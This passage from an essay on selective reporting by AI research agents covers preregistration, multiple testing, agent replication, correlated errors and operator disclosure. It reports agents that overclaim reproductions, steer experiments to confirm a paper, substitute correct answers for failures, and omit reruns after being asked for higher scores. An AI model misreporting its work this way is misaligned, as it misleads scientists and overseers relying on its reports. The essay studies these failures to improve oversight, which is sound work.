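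The method does not help the bird laboratory, whose data are photographs. The equivalent would be to test blurring on photographs taken after the agent registered its plan. Collecting new photographs takes longer than downloading a benchmark, which removes some of the advantage of a fast agent.

### A thousand clean plans

Locking a plan, even perfectly, restricts only that plan. Suppose a laboratory starts 1,000 copies of the bird agent, and each copy registers a different change, locks its plan and tests the change once on its own new photographs. If none of the changes works and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 copies will get a positive result. The number could easily be as low as 36 or as high as 64 by chance.

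Each of these 50 copies can write a paper about a single hypothesis that it registered in advance and tested once, exactly as planned. An auditor who compared every paper with its plan and run log would find nothing wrong. If the laboratory publishes the 50 papers and ignores the other 950 experiments, it recreates Rosenthal's worst case with preregistered studies.

In practice, some of the changes will probably work. The table shows what happens if a test detects a real improvement 80% of the time.

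| Changes that really work (of 1,000) | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 54% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

A psychologist who can run only two studies a year will usually test ideas that seem likely to work, which puts psychology nearer the bottom of the table. Agents have less reason to be selective, and if their experiments cost almost nothing, they may register every idea they have. A preregistered positive result would then be weaker evidence than it is in psychology.

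A reader can detect selective reporting only if the registry lists every plan and its outcome. Fifty positives out of 1,000 tests are what chance alone would produce, whereas 50 out of 60 would be strong evidence that many of the changes work. If the registry lists only plans, a reader can't tell whether the other 950 tests failed, crashed or are still running. Registries for human studies often lack outcomes. In economics, most of the registered hypotheses still had no public results years later. An agent's harness could record each outcome as soon as the test ended, so a missing one would be a reason for suspicion.

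The registry should also record which operator started each agent and which data the agent used. Readers need this to decide which tests belong together before correcting for multiple testing.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central registry that AI scientists would have to use before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registering is extra work for a human team, but an agent's software could do it automatically. The researchers also suggest training future agents on the registry's failures. They acknowledge that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on such a registry and comply with it.

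Their experiment suggests that 1,000 agents might not have 1,000 different ideas. They asked 12 leading models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers, then counted the distinct hypotheses with a measure that treats near-duplicates as less than a full idea. In materials science, ten proposals from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten proposals from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

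Duplicates can also mislead readers. If 100 copies of an agent register the same useless change and test it on the same photographs, their results will mostly agree. About 5% of the time they will agree on a false positive, and a reader may mistake 100 matching papers for 100 successful replications. If each copy uses new photographs, about five will find an improvement and 95 will not, so anyone who searches the registry can see that the change probably doesn't work.

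### A second test on new data

An operator can also treat the first round as exploratory and retest the changes that passed. If all 1,000 changes are useless, only two or three of the 50 false positives will pass a second test at the 5% level. If 50 of the changes work, the second test keeps 32 of the 40 true positives and about two of the 48 false ones. The share of false findings falls from 54% to about 7%, but the second round requires 88 more tests and rejects eight real improvements.

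The second test needs new photographs, because a winner that got lucky on the old ones would win on them again. *Beyond Average Error* followed this principle with simulated data. It developed its hypotheses on ten random seeds, tested them on three new batches of ten, and reported both the separate and combined results.

A study with a locked plan can still depend on earlier results. The two registered experiments in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* followed their plans exactly, but the author designed them after analysing the main results, which the paper discloses. An agent should likewise disclose the work that led to a registered test. The bird agent's paper could describe blurring as the best of twenty exploratory changes, then report the registered test separately.

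### Asking agents to refute their own claims

Preregistration limits how an agent can support a claim but doesn't require it to look for evidence against the claim. Fa and Culjak propose that when an agent helps to produce a claim from existing data, the paper should include a serious attempt to refute it. Scientists often skipped such checks because they took time, but an agent can run them in very little time. Until an experiment confirms the claim, readers should treat it as a hypothesis.

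To show the need for this standard, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both succeeded. For each additional 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale. The second estimated a rise of 0.005, which was not significant.

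The example is weaker than it looks because the two results do not contradict each other, although they could easily seem to. The second agent's confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Many of the differences between the analyses also came from the instructions. The first agent had to account for the survey's design and for factors such as income and education, while the second had to ignore the design and adjust for little besides age and sex.

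Fa and Culjak did not test the standard, and agents could satisfy it selectively. An agent might run 20 checks and report only the five that its claim passed. Requiring a claim to pass every check would be too strict, because a true claim would pass 20 independent checks only 36% of the time if each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The agent would have to register the checks in advance, along with a rule for combining their results. The standard also does not cover null results that never become claims.

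In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent a registry that permanently records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the agent's estimate of the probability that it is true. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only when that probability reaches 80%, and as refuted only when it falls to 20%. In three materials-science tasks, the agent settled or explicitly shelved every hypothesis.

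But the agent never refuted a hypothesis it had initially rated above 70%. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that it may have chosen those hypotheses well or tested them too gently. Hypotheses it made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for support. The more convincing test came at the end of each task, when the agent used its final rule to predict the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

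Somebody other than the author could choose the checks. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers require a working copy of each analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim. A reviewer's agent has less reason to pick easy checks, but if it runs on the same model as the author's agent, it may overlook the same mistakes. It could also report its checks selectively, for example by running 20 and mentioning only the one that the claim failed, so it would need to register its checks too.

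## Who can repeat an agent's experiments

Registering a check in advance achieves little if nobody can carry it out. Outsiders who want to repeat an agent's work may lack the time, the computing power or even access to the model.

### Why replicators are scarce

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a research area and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they can't dismiss the rest as noise.

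Peer reviewers assume that authors have already checked their own work. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this assumption fails when a researcher can produce more work than one person can read. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Replication can be expensive even when agents do it. In July 2026, the research-review company SAI used agents to repeat experiments from the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that the median cost of a full replication was about $8,900, and that 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

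Some work depends on a model that outsiders can't use at any price. In September 2026 OpenAI used an internal model and about ten thousand agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. The run took 88 hours, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that it would have cost a customer at least several million dollars at list prices. The proof checker Lean has verified the result, so readers don't have to repeat the run. Experiments have no equivalent checker, so if the agents had trained bird programs instead, a sceptical reader would have to train some too.

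程 (2026) notes in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that four of the ICML papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat their experiments. The problem is wider for papers written by agents. Repeating the bird experiments takes only photographs and a computer, but a reader may need the same agent to find out how it chose what to report.

Replication has also earned scientists less credit than discovery. That may be changing in machine learning, where the conference NeurIPS now has an official track for replication studies. Its call for papers, *MLRC 2026*, invites studies that use AI to replicate research.

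### Three ways to repeat the work

An outsider can repeat different parts of what the bird agent did:

| Method | In the bird example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Run the agent's saved program on the same photographs | A number that the program did not produce |
| Replication | Write new code for blurring and test it on new photographs | A lucky result, or a quirk of the original code |
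| Rerunning the agent | Give a fresh copy of the agent the laboratory's original request | How often the agent reaches the same conclusion, and what it leaves out |

Agents are already good at rerunning experiments when the released code works. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test of this skill as effectively solved. But released code is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent inspect 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87 came with code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

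Researchers can rerun an agent from the start with different expectations, which they can't do with a human scientist. In one study, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams differed in training, methods and beliefs, so it is hard to tell which of these differences affected their results.

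In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) changed one condition at a time. They gave agents the football data and two other datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and quantity to estimate, and completed 4,946 runs with four language models. The instructions were neutral, described the hypothesis as implausible or plausible, or encouraged the agent to look for support. The most extreme version openly encouraged p-hacking.

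An automated auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid, including more than half of those in which agents were looking for support and 21% to 23% of the others. The wording of the instructions still affected conclusions in the remaining runs. Agents with the most encouraging instructions supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents with the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset.

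The same method could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its report because Epoch AI had asked for a higher score. Researchers could run the model many times on one project and change only the request. If the agent hid results in 60% of runs under one request and 40% under the other, the researchers would need nearly 100 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 a run, which was the model budget in the two case studies of open-ended research, the runs would cost almost $600,000. Bertran and colleagues could do thousands of runs because each lasted an hour at most.

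A single rerun shows little, because the same agent can work differently each time. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, twelve runs on four papers matched all 158 targeted results, but repeated runs split the same paper into different sets of targets and matched its numbers with different precision. More reruns can show how consistent an agent is, but not whether its conclusion is correct. If the bird agent always misuses the same blurring function, every rerun will reach the same wrong conclusion.

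### How well agents replicate

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Salunkhe and colleagues used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what their authors had released. For each paper, they chose the least demanding experiment that would support the main claim, and set the number the agent had to reach and a limit on computing time. Four agents tried each paper once.

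| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The agents seldom ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. A common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. That effort used different papers and standards, and the agents ran on cheaper models because the Claude, GPT and Gemini models cost too much to include. The strongest current agents would probably do better.

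Agents are also unreliable judges of their own success. One agent claimed 43 successful reproductions, but a language-model auditor confirmed only 10. Another claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. In nine of the 400 attempts, the agent's main fault was repeating a number included in the authors' files.

Stronger models struggle outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, most of which require specialised simulation software. GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 papers and earning 59% of the available marks on average. The agents were better at building and running the simulations than at producing results that supported the paper's claim.

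### An agent trained to replicate

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to repeat published experiments. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific applications by removing one results figure at a time. The agent has one hour to redo the experiment, often on a smaller scale, and draw the missing figure, using a seventh of a powerful graphics processor.

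A language model writes a marking scheme for each task without seeing the original figure. A second model inspects the agent's code and actions, compares its figure with the original, and scores five things: the figure's likeness, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and integrity. Falck and colleagues used the average of these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code.

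Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and 60% of the 68 it had not trained on. These comparisons don't show what share of the papers Faraday replicated. The scores are also an uncertain measure of quality, because experts' rankings of the same attempts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the judge's rankings and only 0.30 with one another.

The weaker attempts show that a replicator can be selective too. In one task, the agents had to train a network to produce a regular rhythm. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved version that showed it, an approach that would have "confirmed" the paper whether or not its claim was true. Faraday's programmer began to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found settings that worked.

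Faraday's reward depends partly on the outcome, because two of its five scores are higher when the results match the original paper. This does little harm if the paper's claims are true, and Falck and colleagues chose highly regarded papers. They acknowledge that a larger collection would include results that don't replicate, and would need judges that recognise such cases and agents that report them honestly.

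An agent that can produce convincing evidence for both a claim and its opposite is useless as a replicator. One experiment by Falck and colleagues could become a test for this. A language model rewrote ten figures to make a different claim, usually the opposite of the original, and the agents tried to replicate the new versions. Falck and colleagues were measuring inventiveness, so they did not count how often an agent correctly failed to confirm a false claim.

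### What a failed replication means

Falck and colleagues believe that the results in several papers Faraday failed on were obtained rigorously and reported honestly. They do not treat any of its failures as evidence against a paper.

A failure to reproduce a result may be due to the paper, the agent or chance. In *RECLAIM*, 76 attempts followed the method faithfully but missed the target number. No person had repeated the experiments on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate the agent's errors from ordinary variation between random seeds and machines. Some other attempts failed because software packages did not exist for the processor type.

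Press coverage of the SAI audit shows how easily readers can miss this. SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight of those. 程 counts these 34 among 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and opens by describing the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. 机器之心 reports the same results, but out of 105 papers. 程 later warns that failed reproduction is not fraud, and lists missing files and outdated software among the causes. Some papers did have real faults, including one that advertised a method that trained 0.77% of a model's parameters, when the released version had trained 6.31%.

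In a larger exercise, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents, and 1,221 took part. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers. Authors confirmed several errors that participants had found, but some claimed refutations were themselves wrong.

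Hugging Face's scoring rules removed one reason for replicators to report selectively by giving two points for either a full reproduction or a full refutation of a claim. A small-scale reproduction earned one point, and anything else earned none, so the rules still discouraged honest reports of inconclusive tests.

A failed replication counts more against a claim the more often the replicator succeeds when a claim is true. The table is for a reader who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a replicator that wrongly confirms 5% of false claims. It uses each measured success rate as the rate for true claims, although some of the papers may have been wrong.

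| Replicator | Success rate | Chance the claim is true after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in *PAPERBENCHX* | 14% | 74% | 48% |
| Best agent in *RECLAIM*, with everything released | 41% | 89% | 38% |
| People working without the authors' code | 64% | 93% | 28% |
| An imaginary reliable replicator | 90% | 95% | 10% |

When an agent fails at most of the reproductions it attempts, a success is strong evidence that the original result can be reproduced, but a failure is little evidence that it can't. This assumes that somebody audits the successes. If the agent often claims reproductions it has not achieved, its reported successes are uninformative too.

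### Referees who run the code

A referee can test a paper without replicating it, by looking for a flaw and checking whether it matters. The alphaXiv society of 936 agents tried this in a journal that one of its laboratories founded. The journal's agent referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

Maier reports that referees who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these openly described the limitation. The agent editor said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author who mentions nineteen null results might therefore face the same criticism as one who hides them. Under the earlier audit inequality, with a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 63%, almost no penalty based on these reviews would encourage honesty.

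The criticisms became much more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into programs and ran the programs on the papers' data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees therefore had some sense of which criticisms mattered, but only the programs could show which of the major ones changed the conclusion. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so the 77 cases may cover fewer than 77 papers.

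While reviewing was paused, the agent editor also read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its paper and found that the test answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

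### Ten replicators with the same blind spots

If one agent's failure is weak evidence, running ten agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Agents may share a model, training data and software libraries, and may misread the same vague paragraph in the same way. Maier notes that many agents in the alphaXiv society had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model families.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of these matches would happen by chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

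*PAPERBENCHX* suggests that replicators have the same problem. All ten agents failed to reproduce the same 71 of the 93 papers. If their failures had been independent, given each agent's success rate, all ten would have failed on only about 38. The agents need not have made the same mistakes, since some tasks are harder than others, but either way a reader learns little more from all ten failures than from the best agent's alone. Experts had already run a working version of every task, so all 71 failures were due to the agents. Even if these agents never confirmed a false claim, a claim with a 50% chance of being true would still have a 43% chance after all ten failed to reproduce it, compared with 46% after the best agent alone failed.

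A standard formula shows what correlation costs. Suppose n replicators each estimate the same effect with equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their errors. If σ² is the variance of one estimate, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent replicators it would be σ² / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten replicators and a correlation of 0.6, the equivalent number of independent replicators, m, is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. The table gives m for other cases.

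| Correlation between errors | 3 replicators | 10 replicators | 100 replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

m can't exceed 1/ρ however many replicators there are, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a million agents would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for agents' estimates of the same effect. As a rough guide, the published counts from *PAPERBENCHX* imply that the correlation between two agents' successes averaged between 0.3 and 0.7. At those correlations, ten agents would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.7 independent ones.

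Adding a different kind of replicator helps more than adding copies of the same agent. At a correlation of 0.6, going from one agent to ten adds the equivalent of 0.6 independent replicators. Adding one person who is as accurate as an agent, and whose errors are independent of the agents', adds one full independent replicator. Using new photographs and separately written code also makes errors less alike. Hiding the original result does too, because the replicators then don't all stop searching for bugs when they reach 82%.

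### What gains force and what loses it

Agents make re-execution a stronger check, because a journal could have one rerun the code behind every paper it receives. But re-execution would still reveal nothing about the bird agent's nineteen other changes.

Rerunning the agent is a better way to detect selective reporting than repeating its experiments. A journal could give the laboratory's original request to a hundred fresh copies of the agent, compare each resulting paper with its run log, and count how often the agent leaves out its null results. The journal would have to do this before the developer withdraws the model. If the model is unreleased, only the operator can do it.

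An agent's successful replication, once audited, is good evidence and much cheaper to get than it used to be. An agent's failure to replicate a result is weaker evidence than a competent scientist's, and many failures by similar agents are little more informative than one. Reports of failed replications should therefore include the model and the date, so that others can try again with a better model. Objections from referees who read only the text also carry less weight now that an agent can generate them for a few cents, unless somebody runs the test that each objection implies.

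People will replicate a smaller share of claims, but each attempt is worth more because people are less likely to share the agents' mistakes. They can't check everything, so they might start where agents disagree, as agents did on those 242 ICML papers. Agents can also agree on a wrong result, so people would need to check a random sample of the papers that every agent had confirmed as well.

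## Selection by the people and companies that run agents

Replicators can test only the papers that operators choose to release. This is the main objection to the contrast drawn so far between scientists and agents. An agent has no career, but the people who run it do, and a company that runs agents also has investors and customers. If operators hide failures for the same reasons that scientists do, those failures will stay unpublished even when the agent reports them honestly to the operator.

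Suppose the bird laboratory wants to sell its agent and demonstrates it on twenty research problems. The agent succeeds on only one. It writes an honest paper about each problem, with a complete log, but the laboratory publishes only the successful paper and its log. An auditor will find nothing missing, just as when a laboratory deposits only the log of its best session.

Other scientists don't learn which nineteen approaches failed, as with any file drawer. But customers may also conclude that the agent usually succeeds, when it succeeds 5% of the time. The laboratory profits from that mistake, so it has a strong reason to report selectively even if it has no stake in what scientists conclude about birds.

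### The work behind one accepted paper

The best-documented case involves The AI Scientist v2, the system whose selector often chose attempts by their test scores. In 2025 its developer, the Tokyo company Sakana AI, submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that one paper scored above the average acceptance threshold and the other two did not. The company had agreed on the number of papers with the organisers, and it withdrew the successful one, as they had also agreed in advance.

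Sakana therefore disclosed the result of every submission. But people had picked the three from a larger set, and the announcement called them the "top 3" without giving the size of that set. A technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), added that the system had proposed two batches of about twenty ideas each. The researchers chose three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, later gave these counts:

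| Topic of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for helping networks combine what they know | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Wrongly labelled data | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Detecting pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

It took a total of 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups to produce one paper good enough for a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The later paper reports 136 ideas in the second batch, whereas the technical report gave about twenty.

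Even these figures don't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper. One in three is probably too high, because people had removed weaker work, and one in 37 may be too low, because reviewers never saw the other 34 write-ups. Yamada and colleagues argue that without the filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others and at greater cost. That supports their claim that the system can write an acceptable paper without human editing, but a customer still wouldn't know how often it does. *The AI Scientist-v2* states that the study tested whether at least one paper could pass, not what fraction would.

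Selection by an operator need not favour positive findings. The successful paper reported that a training method had not worked, and the workshop specialised in such results. Sakana's choice of papers could make its system look better than it was without making the training method look better. The team also published a fault it found in the paper's code, an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data.

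Readers who hear about the experiment second-hand may get none of this context. One of the system's developers is on the faculty of the Vector Institute, and the opening paragraph of the institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) mentions the paper that passed but not the two that failed.

### Announcing only the acceptances

A less open developer could have hidden the two rejections. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* warns that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many to blind review, announce the acceptances and never disclose the rejections.

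Reviewers often disagree, so a weak paper has some chance of being accepted, and such a developer can use an agent to try many times. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Suppose reviewers accept half of the papers by a good system and 5% of those by a poor one. Each developer announces a success if reviewers accept at least one of its system's papers. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely the good system's developer is to announce a success than the poor system's developer.

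| Papers submitted | Chance of an announcement, good system | Chance of an announcement, poor system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 6 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

After 60 submissions, the announcement provides almost no evidence of the system's quality. If the developer of the poor system also had to report the total number of submissions, readers would see about three acceptances out of 60 and could judge the system correctly.

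Companies also announce successes that no reviewer has examined. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes its testing, doesn't mention this work. One success doesn't show how often the model fails at similar tasks.

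A failure is harder to hide when outsiders know about the project from the start. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the outside researchers who had supplied the questions would have known if the team had dropped a failed study. The workshop's organisers also knew about all three of Sakana's submissions. Neither arrangement covers what happened earlier. The case-study team tried several models in practice runs before choosing Claude Opus 4.8 as the best, and readers know this only because the team disclosed it.

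### Operators that publish their failures

The research laboratory Lossfunk reported all four of its attempts to produce a paper with AI agents. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a chain of six agents designed to take machine-learning ideas from hypothesis to manuscript. Three attempts failed while the agents were writing the code or evaluating the results. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors.

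The failures make the success easier to interpret. The three failed projects required the agents to train complicated models or coordinate several interacting programs, while the successful one only required them to collect and analyse a language model's answers. Someone who read only the accepted paper might have expected the system to manage all four.

Lossfunk's count of three failures also depended on people judging the results. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so a company that relied on its agents' judgment might have counted fewer. The count does not cover everything the researchers considered, because they had narrowed more than 135 published papers down to four ideas. But they did this before anyone knew the results, so the narrowing could not have hidden a failed experiment.

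Other developers have reported even lower success rates. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on its method. The developers generated about ten ideas for each starting paper to get one that succeeded. People rejected some, and others did no better than the original method. The report cites another system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations. Readers could not work out either rate from the successful papers alone.

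An operator can avoid choosing which results to report by releasing everything. Gusev and Bernal Neira published their agents' unedited output as it stood on 25 September 2026, so readers have to separate the good work from the bad.

The organisers of the alphaXiv society also released a large archive. According to Torres, it holds the society's papers, code, data files, reviews and chat logs. In a blinded comparison, raters had scored the agents' studies above recent human preprints for rigour but below them for novelty and significance. Outsiders can use the archive to check whether the rated studies were typical. Torres does not mention run logs or the raw output of experiments. If the archive lacks these, outsiders could see whether the organisers had left out whole studies, but not whether an agent had left runs out of its paper.

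### What journals, conferences and the law require

Most disclosure rules for AI-written papers cover how the authors used AI, not how many of their projects failed. According to *preprint servers of AI generated papers*, arXiv, the main preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and take responsibility for the whole paper. It also bars them from listing an AI as an author. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, requires only that the author has reviewed the work and checked its accuracy. The bird laboratory could satisfy both sets of rules without mentioning its nineteen failed projects.

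In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example on omitted failed experiments. But authors can answer yes without saying how many experiments failed, and the question covers only the project behind that paper.

The Agents4Science conference asked authors how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, mention no question about abandoned projects, but the conference published all submissions and their reviews, including rejected papers. It accepted 48 of the 253 complete submissions. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions, but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. That implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for these papers and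 21% for the rest, a difference that cannot be calculated from the accepted papers alone.

Torres reports that MoltJournal, the preprint server for agents, also puts every submission, review and decision in a public log. But both records start at submission, so they omit any paper the operator decided not to submit.

As with archives of null results, limits on submissions may make operators more selective. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports that arXiv has accepted only two papers a month from each person since October 2026. Monthly submissions had risen from about 9,900 in September 2016 to about 40,400 ten years later, which arXiv attributes to AI. Under this limit, one member of the bird laboratory would need ten months to submit all twenty papers.

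Frontier AI laws, which apply to the developers of the most capable models, address safety. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a law that will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents from January 2027. California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties and protects whistleblowers. These duties would not cover a research project that merely fails, because that is not a safety incident.

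### Registries and disclosure duties for operators

Many remedies that don't work on an agent can work on its operator. A university group may want another grant, and a company may fear a fine or a lawsuit from misled investors. A registry like the one described earlier could work with little change if operators had to register each project under their own names before it began.

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within about a year, whatever the outcome. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% in total, and that companies complied more often than other sponsors. Regulators had not fined anyone under the law by then. A legal duty to disclose can therefore influence companies even when enforcement is weak, but many results will still be missing.

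The start of an agent's project is harder to identify than the start of a clinical trial, which has a protocol and enrols patients. An agent can start a project after a single prompt, so a company could run it twenty times, call the nineteen failures "tests" and register only the success.

A narrower rule could require any operator that advertises its agent's achievements to state how many projects it started for the same purpose, how many papers it submitted, and how people chose among them. Sakana's published counts show that a company can provide this information without revealing much about how its system works. An operator could still lie about the totals, so somebody would have to check them.

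### Inspectors inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, already examines confidential evidence at AI companies. It looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but its methods could also be used to look for unpublished null results. When METR (2026) updated its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, it also published the original review and an appendix on the differences. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind its conclusions, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report.

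METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. When a report includes such a statement, a company can still use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold a damaging figure, but readers will learn that something important is missing.

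Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

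An embedded evaluator could compare a company's announcements with its internal records and confirm, for example, that an advertised success was one of twenty attempts. The evaluator's agreement with the company would have to include this task and prevent the company from redacting the number of attempts. Even then, the company could publicise a success months before the evaluator revealed the failures. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on the company's consent for access.

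Inspectors will never visit most operators. For a start-up or a university group, the outsiders best placed to check may be those who already hold part of the record. Conference organizers know how many papers a developer submitted, and the company that supplies the language model knows how many sessions the developer paid for. Conferences usually keep rejections confidential, but they could require developers who submit agents' papers to let them publish the total number submitted.
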